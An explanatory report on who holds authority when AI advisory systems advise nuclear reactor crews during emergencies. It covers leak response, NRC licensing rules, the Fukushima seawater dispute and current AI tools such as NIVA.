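# Human operator authority over AI advice in nuclear reactor emergencies

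## What happens in a reactor emergency, and where could AI advice come in?

A nuclear power reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms in a controlled chain reaction, and the plant uses that heat to make steam and then electricity. In an emergency, something threatens the plant's ability to stop the chain reaction, cool the fuel, or contain the radioactivity. Automatic equipment responds first, often within seconds. Licensed operators in the control room then make the decisions, working from written procedures.

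Engineers are now building AI advisory systems for those operators. These systems use machine learning or a language model to diagnose the plant's condition, predict how it will change or recommend actions, but they don't operate any equipment. When the advice conflicts with the crew's judgment, either may be right, and during an accident the crew may have only minutes to work out which. When operators should follow the advice, and what would leave them really free to refuse it, depends a good deal on what they are doing when it arrives. A leak of cooling water is a useful example because it takes a crew through nearly every kind of decision.

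### From the leak to the sump

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, pumps circulate water between the hot core and the steam generators, where its heat turns a separate supply of water into steam for the turbine. The reactor water is at around 300 °C and stays liquid only because a tank called the pressuriser keeps it at about 2,250 pounds per square inch (psi). A thick-walled building called the containment encloses the reactor and this circuit.

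Suppose a pipe a few inches wide cracks. Water sprays into the containment and the reactor pressure drops. For a small leak, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the reactor trips at about 1,860 psi, which means control rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction. At about 1,760 psi, another signal starts emergency cooling. Both signals come from the protection system, fixed-logic equipment that acts when a measurement crosses a set limit, without any action by the operators.

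After the trip, the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive, and the control rods cannot stop their decay. The worked examples in the American Nuclear Society's standard for calculating this decay heat, *Decay Heat Power in Light Water Reactors*, give 6.1% of full power one second after shutdown, 2% after about a quarter of an hour and just under 1% after nearly three hours. These figures imply about 1.4% at one hour and a little over 0.5% after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 0.5% is enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. After the first quarter of an hour, waiting ten times as long only about halves the heat. Rochman (2024), a review for a working group of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, warns that over the first seconds to days this heat can damage the plant's safety barriers if nothing removes it.

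During a leak, water must be replaced fast enough to keep the fuel covered. The emergency-cooling chapter of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes how this happens at the reference plant the NRC uses for teaching. In a small leak, the high-pressure pumps deliver water first, then the medium-pressure pumps. If the pressure keeps falling, tanks of water under compressed nitrogen empty into the system without a pump. The low-pressure pumps, which move far more water, come last. This phase is "completely automatic", but if the leak is so small that inflow comes to match outflow, the pressure stops falling and an operator has to bring it down further.

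The automatic response lasts only until the pumps' water supply runs low. The pumps draw on a storage tank of at least 428,000 gallons (about 1.6 million litres), and when it is down to 48%, the crew must switch them to the sump, a pit low in the containment where the leaked water has collected. At the reference plant, the low-pressure pumps stop automatically at that level. Operators then start cooling water to the heat exchangers, close the valves from the tank, open the valves from the sump and restart the pumps. Some plants automate part of this switch. Around 24 hours later, operators manually reverse much of the flow through the core so that boron, the neutron absorber dissolved in the water, does not build up and crystallise on the fuel.

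If the switch to the sump fails, the core keeps heating up, the remaining water boils off and the fuel is damaged. An older NRC risk study, which the manual summarises, attributed between 18% and 59% of the estimated frequency of core damage at three American plants to leaks of this general kind. The estimated total was most sensitive to component faults and operator errors in setting up recirculation from the sump. The machinery handles most of the opening minutes, and the crew's work matters more as the accident goes on.

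### The crew and its procedures

A small crew runs the control room. It is led by a senior operator, who is licensed both to operate the controls and to direct other licensed operators. Reactor operators work the panels, and a shift technical advisor, usually an engineer, monitors the state of the whole plant. The technical support centre, an on-site team of engineers and managers, assists the control room, but its members have to gather first, so the crew handles the start of an accident largely alone.

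*Concept of an intelligent operator support system for initial emergency responses* (Kang and Lee, 2022) divides the crew's work into detecting what has changed, assessing the situation, planning a response and carrying it out. Planning mostly means choosing the right procedure and finding the steps that apply. The crew also has to check whether the action worked.

After a trip, the crew follows emergency operating procedures, which are written steps for keeping or restoring the safety functions. These procedures have the crew check that its actions worked. *SI Termination Following Excessive RCS Cooldown*, a procedure for stopping safety injection (the emergency pumping of water into the reactor) after the reactor has cooled too fast, shows the usual format. One column lists each action and the expected response, and the next lists the steps to take if that response does not appear. Once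 the pumps are off, the crew checks that the reactor water is still safely below boiling point and that the level in the pressuriser is not dropping. If the crew cannot maintain both conditions, it restarts injection by hand and returns to the reactor trip procedure.

Kang and Lee describe the emergency procedures for the APR1400, a Korean reactor design. After the reactor trips, the crew takes standard actions to secure the most urgent safety functions, then follows a diagnostic flowchart. If the symptoms match a known accident, the crew moves to the recovery procedure for that accident, and the shift technical advisor then rechecks the safety functions every 15 minutes. If a function fails the check, the crew returns to the flowchart and moves to a procedure for restoring that function. If the symptoms match no known accident, the crew goes straight to the function-restoring procedures,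 taking the most urgent first.

All this is laborious, and mistakes can contribute to core damage, so engineers want to give crews some help. On a simulator of a Westinghouse-type plant, Kang and Lee counted 71 devices or instruments that operators must check in the first procedure, excluding the diagnosis. Many of those checks are irrelevant to the accident at hand, because a written procedure has to cover other accidents too. They also cite a Korean risk assessment in which human error accounted for 44% of the estimated frequency of core damage.

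AI advice could most obviously help with diagnosis. An older Westinghouse instruction, *Immediate Actions and Diagnostics*, lists four conditions for the crew to tell apart: a false start of safety injection, a leak of reactor coolant, a loss of coolant on the steam side, and a broken steam generator tube, through which reactor water escapes into the steam side. The diagnosis changes what the crew does next. The Westinghouse Owners Group's *Emergency Response Guidelines* have separate guidelines for a loss of reactor coolant and for stopping injection after a false start.

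The importance of a correct diagnosis depends on how the plant organises its procedures. If they are organised by event, the crew must identify the accident before it can choose the right one. This works well when the accident was foreseen and the crew has recognised it, but badly when the crew misidentifies it or two accidents happen at once. Procedures organised by symptom start from what the instruments show, such as a falling water level or a rising core temperature, so a crew can restore a water level without knowing which pipe broke. According to Kang and Lee, plants had only event-based procedures before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, in *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, report that every western country with a large nuclear programme has since recognised the benefits of working from symptoms.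 Their plant, Point Lepreau in Canada, keeps two tracks, one for upsets whose cause the crew has recognised and another for those that have simply pushed the critical measurements out of bounds.

Crews using symptom-based procedures still need to diagnose the accident. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report from the years after Three Mile Island, raises the concern that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, which leaves the crew with an ambiguous picture and an ineffective response. Modern procedures combine diagnosis with regular checks of the safety functions, which is a sensible compromise. A correct diagnosis gets the crew to the best procedure quickly, and the checks give it a way to recover from a wrong one.

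If the fuel is failing or about to fail, these procedures no longer fit and the plant turns to its severe accident guidelines. The guidelines set out options and their drawbacks more than fixed steps, and staff in the technical support centre do much of the work of weighing those options.

### Fixed logic, AI and the control loop

Much of the equipment that responds to a reactor emergency already acts without people, and none of it so far is AI. The protection-system chapter of the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes two complete and independent trains of circuits. When a circuit senses an unsafe condition, it signals the logic cabinets, and the protective action follows if enough signals coincide. An engineer can read that logic off a diagram and test it against every combination of inputs. The NRC's 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* uses reactor protection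 as its example of automation, meaning action by rules that people wrote in advance. In what the plan calls an autonomous system, training on data determines when the system acts and what it does.

Andreas Bye (2026) maps the control loop in *AI and Operational Boundaries* to show where AI might be used. He defines the loop as every function that directly influences the state of the plant in real time, and he counts the operators as part of it. Bye works at the Halden project in Norway, which studies how people and technology work together in nuclear plants.

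Bye puts ordinary process control, such as holding the level of a tank, at the centre of his map. He mentions a machine-learning controller that ran a tank in the chemical industry where a conventional controller could not. He thinks something similar might work in a nuclear plant if engineers limit it to a few inputs and outputs, test it for exactly that use and keep conventional safety systems as a backup. The safety loop surrounds process control and shuts the plant down when control fails. Engineers who work on this loop rely on diverse equipment, analogue backups and formal methods, and many have been sceptical even of ordinary digital electronics. To Bye, this part of the plant does not seem ready for AI.

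Next is the control room, where he sees a role for AI at every stage, from filtering large numbers of alarms to diagnosis and running procedures. He also draws a path that bypasses the control room, in which software acts on the plant and operators can interrupt it. Maintenance, design and searches through reports of past events are outside the loop, and engineers doing that work have time to check the software's output.

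Work outside that outer boundary can still affect an emergency. A maintenance error can leave a hidden fault that an operator discovers months later. A language model that searches old incident reports is an office tool until somebody consults it during an accident. Bye thinks anyone who uses such a tool to advise the control room, or to help outside experts change the process as it runs, should treat it as an advisory system inside the loop. By that reasoning, the technical support centre is also inside the loop.

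Bye writes that developers of language models may be content with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates nearer one in a million. The comparison is fair for a machine whose output reaches the pumps unchecked, but less fair for an adviser. No human crew comes near one error in a million either, and a crew with a fallible adviser could still do better than a crew alone, depending on whether it catches the bad advice.

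The NRC's plan sorts uses of AI into levels by how much they leave to people. The NRC calls these levels "notional" and expects that the higher ones, which leave less to people, may need closer regulatory scrutiny. The last column gives an example of each level for the leak.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | People and fixed logic only | The sequence described above |
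| 1: Insight | AI assists people on matters that would not affect safety, security or control | Software helps to schedule paperwork after the event |
| 2: Collaboration | AI makes recommendations that could affect safety; a person vets them and carries them out | Software recommends the switch to the sump; an operator checks and makes it |
| 3: Operation | AI decides and acts under human oversight | Software makes the switch; an operator watches and can stop it |
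| 4: Fully autonomous | AI acts without reliance on human oversight | Software makes the switch and no one need watch |

Advice to a crew in an emergency belongs at Level 2, where a person must decide before anything happens. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense. At Level 3, the action goes ahead if the person does nothing.

Level 2 relies on operators vetting the advice. Operators defer to advice when they act on it because the system gave it, without a check that could have led them to reject it. An operator who compares a recommendation with a separate instrument, and would have refused it if the two had disagreed, has followed the advice but not deferred to it. Operators override advice when they reject or change it or, where a machine acts by itself, when they stop or reverse its action. Crews already override fixed logic, for instance when they shut off pumps that started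 on a false signal. If operators habitually defer, a Level 2 system works in practice much like an unsupervised Level 3 system, even if the licence documents classify it as Level 2.

### Where wrong advice would do its damage

During the leak, AI could first advise the crew when the alarms sound. Software that ranks or hides alarms might keep the crew from seeing the one that reports a failed injection pump. Without making any wrong decision, the crew would then not check the pump, and the fuel would get less water than everyone assumed until somebody noticed the low flow.

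A wrong diagnosis is more dangerous, and the worst mistake here is to call the leak a false start. The crew would then turn to the steps for stopping injection and, if it accepted the diagnosis without checking, shut off the water that was keeping the core covered. Operators at Three Mile Island cut back injection because they misread the situation themselves; no AI was involved. Treating a false start as a leak is less dangerous, though it can overfill the system with water.

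AI can combine diagnosis and choice of procedure into a single step. In Kang and Lee's design, an AI model diagnoses the fault and shows the result on a button, and pressing it opens the matching procedure. If the true fault were a broken steam generator tube but the button opened the procedure for an ordinary leak, the crew would lose time on the wrong steps while reactor water escaped, bypassing the containment.

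Kang and Lee answer part of this worry by arguing that later procedures repeat the safety-critical tasks, so an early omission should cause no significant problem. This is a good argument for the rule-based part of their system, where they make it, but it covers a wrong diagnosis only if the later checks are independent. A technical advisor who rereads the instruments every 15 minutes has a fair chance of finding the error, much better than one who reads a summary from the same software. Kang and Lee call misinformation, along with information overload, the most problematic issue with their system.

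Advice about actions also has to be well timed. If the crew switches to the sump too early, there may be too little water in it to feed the pumps. If it switches too late, the tank runs down and the pumps lose their supply. Either way, the plant can lose the cooling the switch was meant to preserve, and the crew may have little time to recover it. Operators can easily check a recommendation to switch, since the tank has level gauges and the procedure gives the set point.

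Wrong advice at the confirmation stage would remove the crew's protection against earlier mistakes. Suppose the crew has stopped injection and the software reports that conditions are stable while the pressuriser level is falling. An operator who accepts the report will not restart the pumps, so the written step meant to catch the error will fail.

The technical support centre would probably want forecasts of how long the tank will last or when the core will begin to uncover. An overly optimistic forecast could lead people to repair the wrong pump first. Errors become more likely after fuel damage begins, because heat and radiation may have disabled some of the instruments, leaving both the software and anyone who tries to check it with poor data.

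## Who has authority in a reactor emergency now?

American law leaves emergency decisions at a reactor to people, mostly those who hold a personal licence from the NRC. These rules largely determine who may accept AI advice, though nobody wrote them with AI in mind. They also give the operator at the control panel less power than one might expect.

### Who may touch the controls

The main rules are in 10 CFR 50.54, the section of the Code of Federal Regulations that sets conditions for every power reactor's operating licence. Paragraph (i) allows only licensed operators and senior operators to manipulate the controls, with exceptions for supervised trainees and people loading fuel. While the reactor is running, a licensed person must be at the controls and a senior operator must be in the control room.

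The eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, known as Part 55, defines "controls" narrowly, as only the equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity, which is the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away. The drive that moves a control rod is plainly a control, but a valve between the sump and an injection pump probably isn't. Under paragraph (j) of 50.54, people may operate other equipment that might affect reactivity or power only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. The strictest rule therefore covers control of the chain reaction, which the control rods have normally stopped within seconds of the trip. For much of the cooling work that follows, the crew's authority rests more on the plant's own procedures and chain of command.

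An operator's licence belongs to a person. Part 55 defines both operators and senior operators as individuals. Each must pass a written examination and an operating test, and see a physician every two years. Under the eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*, the holder can't transfer the licence or any right under it.

ANSI N18.7, a 1976 industry standard that the NRC endorsed, adds two duties that bear on AI advice. Operators must shut the reactor down when they judge its safety to be in jeopardy, and they must believe their instruments and respond conservatively unless they have shown the readings to be wrong. If software conflicts with a gauge, the operator must therefore start by believing the gauge. This is a sensible default, but it can fail, as it did at Three Mile Island, where the pressuriser level read high while the core was losing water.

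### Departing from the licence

A reactor's licence comes with technical specifications, which set limits such as the minimum concentration of boron in the emergency water tank or the number of injection pumps that must be in working order. In an accident, keeping to them may be impossible or dangerous. Paragraph (x) of 50.54 therefore lets a plant take "reasonable action" that departs from its licence if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would protect people adequately is "immediately apparent". Under paragraph (y), a senior operator, at minimum, must approve the departure beforehand.

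The plant doesn't have to ask the regulator first, as NRC guidance on enforcement confirms, but it must report a departure from its technical specifications within an hour. Paragraph (x) permits departures but doesn't require them, so a senior operator who decides against one hasn't violated it.

Part 53, the NRC's 2026 rule for new reactors, keeps nearly the same wording. Paragraph 53.740(h), in the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, sets the same two conditions and again requires prior approval from a senior operator or, at some new classes of plant, a "generally licensed reactor operator". Paragraph (e) makes a larger change, which concerns equipment other than controls. At existing plants, a licensed operator must know about and consent to the use of such equipment, whereas at a Part 53 plant a licensed operator only has to be monitoring plant conditions at the time. That operator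 can object, but their consent isn't required.

Some people in the industry took the phrase "as a minimum" in paragraph (y) to mean that a senior operator must always agree to a departure. A template for security plans, which the NRC's staff had approved in 2004, required even the emergency director, the manager in overall charge of the response, to obtain a senior operator's approval. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft for public comment, rejects that reading and treats the senior operator as only the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If more senior managers are available, the decision passes to them as "higher authorities in the chain of command", and they need neither an operator's licence nor a senior operator's agreement.

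The draft traces this position to the NRC's 1983 explanation of the rule and a 1986 letter from the NRC to a utility. A plant may require both approvals, but the NRC does not require it to. The NRC issued the final version, RIS 2008-26, that October, and its *Regulatory Issue Summaries* page still lists it with no sign of withdrawal.

A reasonable argument for the NRC's view is that a departure can affect people well beyond the plant, and a manager who sees the whole emergency may be better placed to weigh those effects than a supervisor watching one set of panels. However, the manager who approves the departure may never have run a reactor. Paragraph (l) reduces this problem a little by requiring the people who direct the licensed operators' work to be senior operators, so the manager's decision passes through someone who understands its effect on the reactor. But paragraphs (x) and (y)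 don't give that person a veto.

Paragraph (dd) also lets a plant depart from its licence in a national security emergency, to meet objectives that the national command authority sets through the NRC. Such a departure does not need a senior operator's approval, because the approval requirement in paragraph (y) refers only to paragraph (x).

The NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook. The changes would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) goes through 17 main provisions of the proposal, which the agency unveiled in July. The topics include emergency preparedness and longer licence renewals, but none of the 17 provisions concerns who may approve an emergency departure.

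### How command leaves the control room

When an accident begins, the shift manager, a senior operator, usually holds every kind of authority. *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans* (1980), which the NRC wrote with the Federal Emergency Management Agency, calls for someone on every shift who can start emergency measures "immediately and unilaterally". The shift manager fills this role until relieved. He or she also runs the crew, and must classify the emergency within 15 minutes of the first clear signs and notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes after declaring it.

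The technical support centre typically takes about an hour to staff. A senior plant manager then formally takes over as emergency director. Later, staff at an emergency operations facility, often some miles away, take over contact with the state and advice on evacuation. The shift manager continues to run the control room as the crew works through its procedures.

These arrangements are binding because paragraph (q) of 50.54 obliges the plant to follow its emergency plan. The plant needs the NRC's approval for any change that would make the plan less effective. In practice, one person holds both operational and emergency command for roughly the first hour. After that, two people in different rooms divide these roles, and the one with emergency command may have no operator's licence.

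The split widens once fuel damage begins. In the Westinghouse guidance, the usual sign is a temperature above 1,200 °F (about 650 °C) where water leaves the core, after the crew's attempts to restore cooling have failed. Engineers in the technical support centre then assess the plant and propose strategies, a decision-maker (normally the emergency director) chooses one, and the control room carries it out. This makes sense for a choice such as venting the containment, which releases some radioactive gas to keep the building from failing. Nobody can make that choice from gauge readings alone, and the crew can't see its consequences outside the plant.

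The control room is therefore no longer where the hardest decisions are made or where the most useful forecasts would arrive. After Fukushima, the NRC considered requiring severe accident guidelines, but the Commission declined in 2015, so American plants keep them under an industry commitment.

### The shift technical advisor

The nuclear industry already has an advisor who works with the control room crew but has no command authority. After Three Mile Island, the NRC's lessons-learned task force concluded in 1979 that the crew had lacked engineering knowledge when it most needed it. The NRC then required plants to have a shift technical advisor on every shift. The advisor needed a degree in engineering or science, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves during accidents. The advisor also had to be able to reach the control room within ten minutes.

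The advisor was supposed to assess the accident and advise the shift supervisor without operating equipment or taking command. The role was meant to keep one person in the room free from other tasks. Operators working through a procedure can become attached to their first explanation of what has gone wrong, and someone who isn't operating equipment is more likely to notice if that explanation doesn't fit the evidence.

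In a 1985 policy statement, the NRC let plants give the job to one of the senior operators on shift, and preferred that arrangement. An adviser with a senior licence has more standing with the crew and, under paragraph (y), can approve a departure from the licence. But a plant that combines the jobs loses some of the independence that justified the adviser's post, especially on a busy shift.

An AI advisory system resembles the shift technical advisor's post in its original form, which carried technical knowledge but no command. The precedent shows that American regulators have been willing to give the crew expert advice without changing who decides. It supports AI less than it seems to, though, because the shift technical advisor reads the instruments, can answer questions about how he or she reached a conclusion, and works for the plant under a supervisor who knows how good that person's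 judgment has been. The NRC could also test the qualifications for the post because it knew what an engineering education was supposed to teach.

### Seawater at Fukushima

The best-known dispute over command in a reactor accident took place at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, on March 12, 2011. A tsunami the day before had knocked out nearly all power at Unit 1, and its fuel was overheating. Workers had been pumping in fresh water from fire engines since before dawn. By mid-afternoon they had delivered about 80 tonnes, and the fresh water was running out. At 14:54 Masao Yoshida, the site superintendent, ordered a switch to seawater.

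Seawater ruins a reactor, but Unit 1 was worth little by then. Preparing to inject it took hours longer than planned because a hydrogen explosion at 15:36 wrecked the hoses and drove the workers away. They laid new hoses, drew seawater from a pit that the tsunami had filled, and began injecting it at 19:04.

Officials in Tokyo were still discussing seawater injection. The industry minister had already ordered the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), to inject seawater. Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked whether it could restart the chain reaction, and the head of the Nuclear Safety Commission didn't rule that out. Seawater was no more likely to do so than the fresh water already going in, since the chlorine in salt absorbs some neutrons. Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO figure at the prime minister's office, telephoned Yoshida, learned that injection had begun and told him to stop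 because the prime minister hadn't yet approved it. TEPCO's headquarters agreed that the site should suspend injection.

Yoshida thought that stopping the injection could be disastrous, partly because nobody could promise that the pumps would start again. He quietly told the man in charge of the injection to ignore the order to stop that he was about to give. He then gave the order loudly enough for headquarters to hear over the video link, and the water kept flowing. Kan approved the injection shortly before 20:00, and at about 20:20 headquarters told the site to resume it.

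For two months, the official account included a 55-minute interruption, for which opposition politicians blamed Kan. On May 26, TEPCO announced that there had been no interruption. It later verbally reprimanded Yoshida.

The official inquiries mostly supported the staff on site. The government's own investigation committee, led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, concluded in 2012 that such a decision belongs first to the plant's operator, which knows the conditions on site and has the technical knowledge. The committee said the government should step in only if the operator's response is inadequate. The parliamentary commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa found in the same year that direct intervention from the prime minister's office had confused the chain of command and taken up the site staff's time. It also faulted TEPCO's headquarters for passing on the politicians' wishes instead of defending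 the technical judgment of its own staff.

Yoshida's disobedience was right on what he knew, but it may have made little difference to Unit 1. TEPCO's later analyses found that most of the melting happened before the seawater arrived, and in 2013 the company reported that some of the injected water had escaped into other pipes before reaching the reactor. The morning after he disobeyed, workers had a seawater line ready for Unit 3 when a TEPCO official at the prime minister's office urged him to use fresh water first. Yoshida complied and had them change the line. The fresh water ran out about three hours after injection began, and nearly an hour passed before seawater replaced it.

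In both episodes, the same superintendent at the same plant received much the same kind of advice from Tokyo. Whether he complied seems to have depended on how certain he was and how he read the pressure at that moment, which is a fragile basis for safety. Because he deceived headquarters, officials worked from a false record of the accident for two months. A superintendent who has to pretend to obey has responsibility for the plant without matching authority.

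The American rules wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. The NRC reads them as passing the decision on an emergency departure to more senior managers "if available", but its 2008 draft doesn't define availability or require those managers to be on site, so a corporate executive on the telephone might qualify. A good plant emergency plan removes that ambiguity by naming the emergency director as the person who decides.

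### Japan, Britain and the international standards

After the Fukushima accident, Japan's new regulator adopted standards in 2013 that require plants to put safety ahead of protecting equipment. Plants must also set criteria in advance for the actions that come first in a severe accident, including the use of seawater. This addresses the problem at Fukushima more directly than a general grant of authority would, because a superintendent who meets a written criterion can cite it if someone in Tokyo questions the decision.

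Britain relies much more on the operating company. Condition 12 of the standard nuclear site licence requires the company to appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise work that may affect safety. Unlike the NRC, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation doesn't license each of them, though it can notify the company that a person is unfit for the role. A British plant therefore has more freedom to decide which posts carry authority, and its arrangements deserve closer inspection.

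The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes standards that many countries build into their own law. *Preparedness and Response for a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency* (2015) requires each nuclear power plant to have someone on site at all times who can classify an emergency and start the on-site response "without consultation". The IAEA's guide *Accident Management Programmes for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) recommends that plants settle in advance who decides at each stage and how that authority passes from one person to the next.

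All of these systems allow command to move up as an accident gets worse. They differ mainly in whether the state vets the individual, as in the United States, or the employer does, as in Britain.

### When the recommendation comes from software

Suppose that, in the leak described earlier, the switch to the sump has failed and the storage tank is almost empty. An AI advisory system recommends refilling the tank from the fire main. This would keep the core covered, but fire-main water contains no boron, so it would also dilute the tank below the concentration that the technical specifications require. At an existing American plant, the rules on who may approve this are as follows.

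| Who | Could they approve the departure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator | No | Ranks below the minimum in paragraph (y) |
| Senior operator | Yes, unless a more senior manager is available to decide | Meets the minimum |
| Shift technical advisor | Only with a senior operator's licence | The advisory post carries no command |
| Emergency director | Yes, with or without an operator's licence | Higher in the chain of command |
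| Engineer at the software's supplier | No | Has no place in the plant's chain of command |
| AI advisory system | No | Has neither a licence nor a rank |

The law on AI is clearest in the last row. Software can't be an "individual" who takes an examination and is seen by a physician, and in the NRC's reading it isn't one of the "senior licensee personnel". A senior operator couldn't lend it a licence either. Approval must also come before the action, so a design can't have the software open the valve and give the crew 30 seconds to cancel. Paragraph (h) of 53.740, on emergency departures, names only people, and the omission of software looks deliberate, because Part 53 gives automation authority elsewhere. When a plant varies its output to follow demand on the grid, paragraph (f) lets an automated control system refuse a demand that could threaten safe operation, with no operator involved.

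What the human approver has to do is much less clear, because paragraph (y) requires approval but sets no standard for it. A senior operator who checks the tank level, asks the shift technical advisor what unborated water would do to the core and then agrees has approved the departure. An operator who only glances at the screen and nods has deferred to the software, but seems to have approved the departure too, and the record might look the same in both cases.

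The drafters of the 1983 rule presumably meant "immediately apparent" to describe what a trained crew could see under pressure. Software might search hundreds of permitted options in a few seconds and find one that the crew would have missed. If that option is on the screen, a senior operator would have trouble arguing that it wasn't apparent, so a plant with an AI adviser may have less freedom to depart from its licence than a plant without one. That could improve safety if the option works. But if the option appears only because the software has misread a valve position, the crew may lose time on it while the tank runs dry. A more worrying case is when the software reports that no permitted action remains. That report is evidence for the second condition, but the people approving the departure still have to judge whether the report is true.

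For the operator-licensing rules in Part 55, only a written interpretation by the NRC's General Counsel binds the Commission, unless the Commission has specifically authorised another in writing. A plant therefore can't rely much on informal reassurance from the regulator's staff. The clause setting this rule expires in January 2027 unless the NRC extends it. A plant can add an AI system to its emergency plan without prior approval if its own analysis shows that the change doesn't make the plan less effective. The plant would therefore be the first to judge whether an adviser that is usually right and occasionally very wrong reduces effectiveness.

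The hardest case for operators is probably one in which they never see the software. Engineers in the technical support centre run the forecast, the emergency director accepts it, and the control room receives an order to refill the tank. Nothing in 50.54 requires anyone to tell the senior operator that the order is based on software advice. Refusing it would mean overruling the emergency director, which takes much more nerve than ignoring advice on a screen.

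## What AI advisory systems exist, and how well do they work?

Software that could forecast an accident for an emergency director is still at the research stage. Most of the AI that American plants had adopted by late 2026 searches documents and helps with paperwork. Researchers in South Korea, China, Japan and the United States have built systems to advise people during an accident or a fault that might lead to one, and have tested some with students on simulators.

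### What plants use now

The main example is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the company Atomic Canyon made available to all US nuclear plants in August 2026. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry safety body, sponsored it and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) managed the project, according to *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation to an NRC symposium. The industry piloted it for six months before the launch, and early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors.

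World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes NIVA's two parts. A Knowledge Assistant uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and an Operating Experience Assistant finds reports of past events. Atomic Canyon trained the search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents. Models of this type turn the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, so that text with similar meanings gets similar numbers. The software retrieves the passages that most closely match the question, and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations.

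A tool like this can retrieve the wrong passage or misstate the right one. A reader who opens the citation will usually catch a misstatement, but a wrong passage is harder to catch because a report about a different pump model can look relevant.

Plants have adopted such tools quickly. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) cites IEEE Spectrum reporting that AI was offered at nearly all 94 American reactors during the year and accepted at most of them. Nuclearn, a supplier, says it has more than 65 American partners. Much of the demand comes from a staff shortage. In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, says he sees no way for the industry to meet its expansion goals unless generative AI extends what its workers can do.

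IEEE Spectrum reports that the NIVA and Nuclearn language models "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". The launch reports don't mention NIVA being connected to live plant readings or having a role in the emergency procedures. Lauderdale expects people to remain involved in running plants for a very long time, according to *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

An engineer in the technical support centre could still consult NIVA during an accident. During the leak, for example, the engineer might ask how other plants recovered a pump that had lost its water supply, and a good answer could save an hour of searching. Asking for the tank level at which to switch to the sump would be riskier, because NIVA draws on documents for the whole industry. Atomic Canyon also sells Neutron, which searches a station's own procedures and maintenance records. With either tool,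 the engineer can use a citation to check what a document says, but not whether it applies to the plant's present condition.

NIVA may soon move closer to operations with a troubleshooting assistant. Austin's March schedule placed it in the second quarter of 2026, but by August Atomic Canyon was aiming only for a pilot later in the year. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the assistant will suggest which equipment may have failed and guide staff through the problem step by step, with citations for each suggestion. If an operator acts on its suggestion that an injection pump has failed, NIVA's advice will be the kind that the NRC puts at Level 2.

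There is little public evidence on how often NIVA is right. Austin's slides label every screenshot as unverified output, a sensible precaution in a pilot. Nuclear Engineering International writes that earlier work at the Diablo Canyon plant in California proved the models could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but gives no error rate.

Plants also use AI for other routine work. Burkett's *AI at work* (2025) reports that staff at Southern Nuclear have built their own assistants with Microsoft's Copilot. The tool closest to the reactor is probably ThermalLimits.ai, which forecasts how near the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its heat limits. Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* (2025) names Constellation and Southern Nuclear as partners in that work. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn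 and the simulator company GSE Solutions are adding AI to operator training simulators. None of these tools advises crews in emergencies, although the simulators could give crews their first experience of working with one that does.

### Diagnosing the event and finding the right steps

Idaho National Laboratory's computerised operator support system, a control-room project of the 2010s, aimed to detect faults, diagnose them and recommend responses. *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures* (Park, McComb and colleagues, 2026) describes systems of this type as advisory, with final judgment and control left to the operator. Argonne National Laboratory has since developed PRO-AID, which monitors a plant in real time. According to Human Progress' *Nuclear power is back and now AI can help manage the reactors*, it uses automated reasoning to diagnose problems and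 language models to explain them to staff.

Most of the newer diagnosis research uses neural networks. Researchers simulate many accidents, label each run with its cause and train a network to recognise the pattern of changing pressures, levels and temperatures. The network often has a form of memory, because a single reading is not very informative. A pressuriser level that has been steady at 40% for an hour means something different from one that has dropped to 40% from 60% in the last minute. The network outputs a score for each accident on a fixed list.

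Operators have difficulty judging a diagnosis given only as a label, so *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a display that offers several candidate diagnoses with a confidence level for each. It also shows the measurements behind them, whether the plant meets the entry conditions of the matching procedure, and how much time remains before the reactor trips. The module is for abnormal events, which are faults that operators try to correct before a trip. The paper covers the module's design but not its effect on operators.

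Cho and Lee work at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) in South Korea, where Lee and another colleague, Jung Sung Kang, have developed the Emergency Guidance Intelligent System (EGIS). EGIS rearranges the emergency procedures as the accident progresses. *Conceptual design of dynamic emergency operating procedural system for NPPs* describes the current version, and its treatment of the leak shows how a recommendation can be derived from sensor data.

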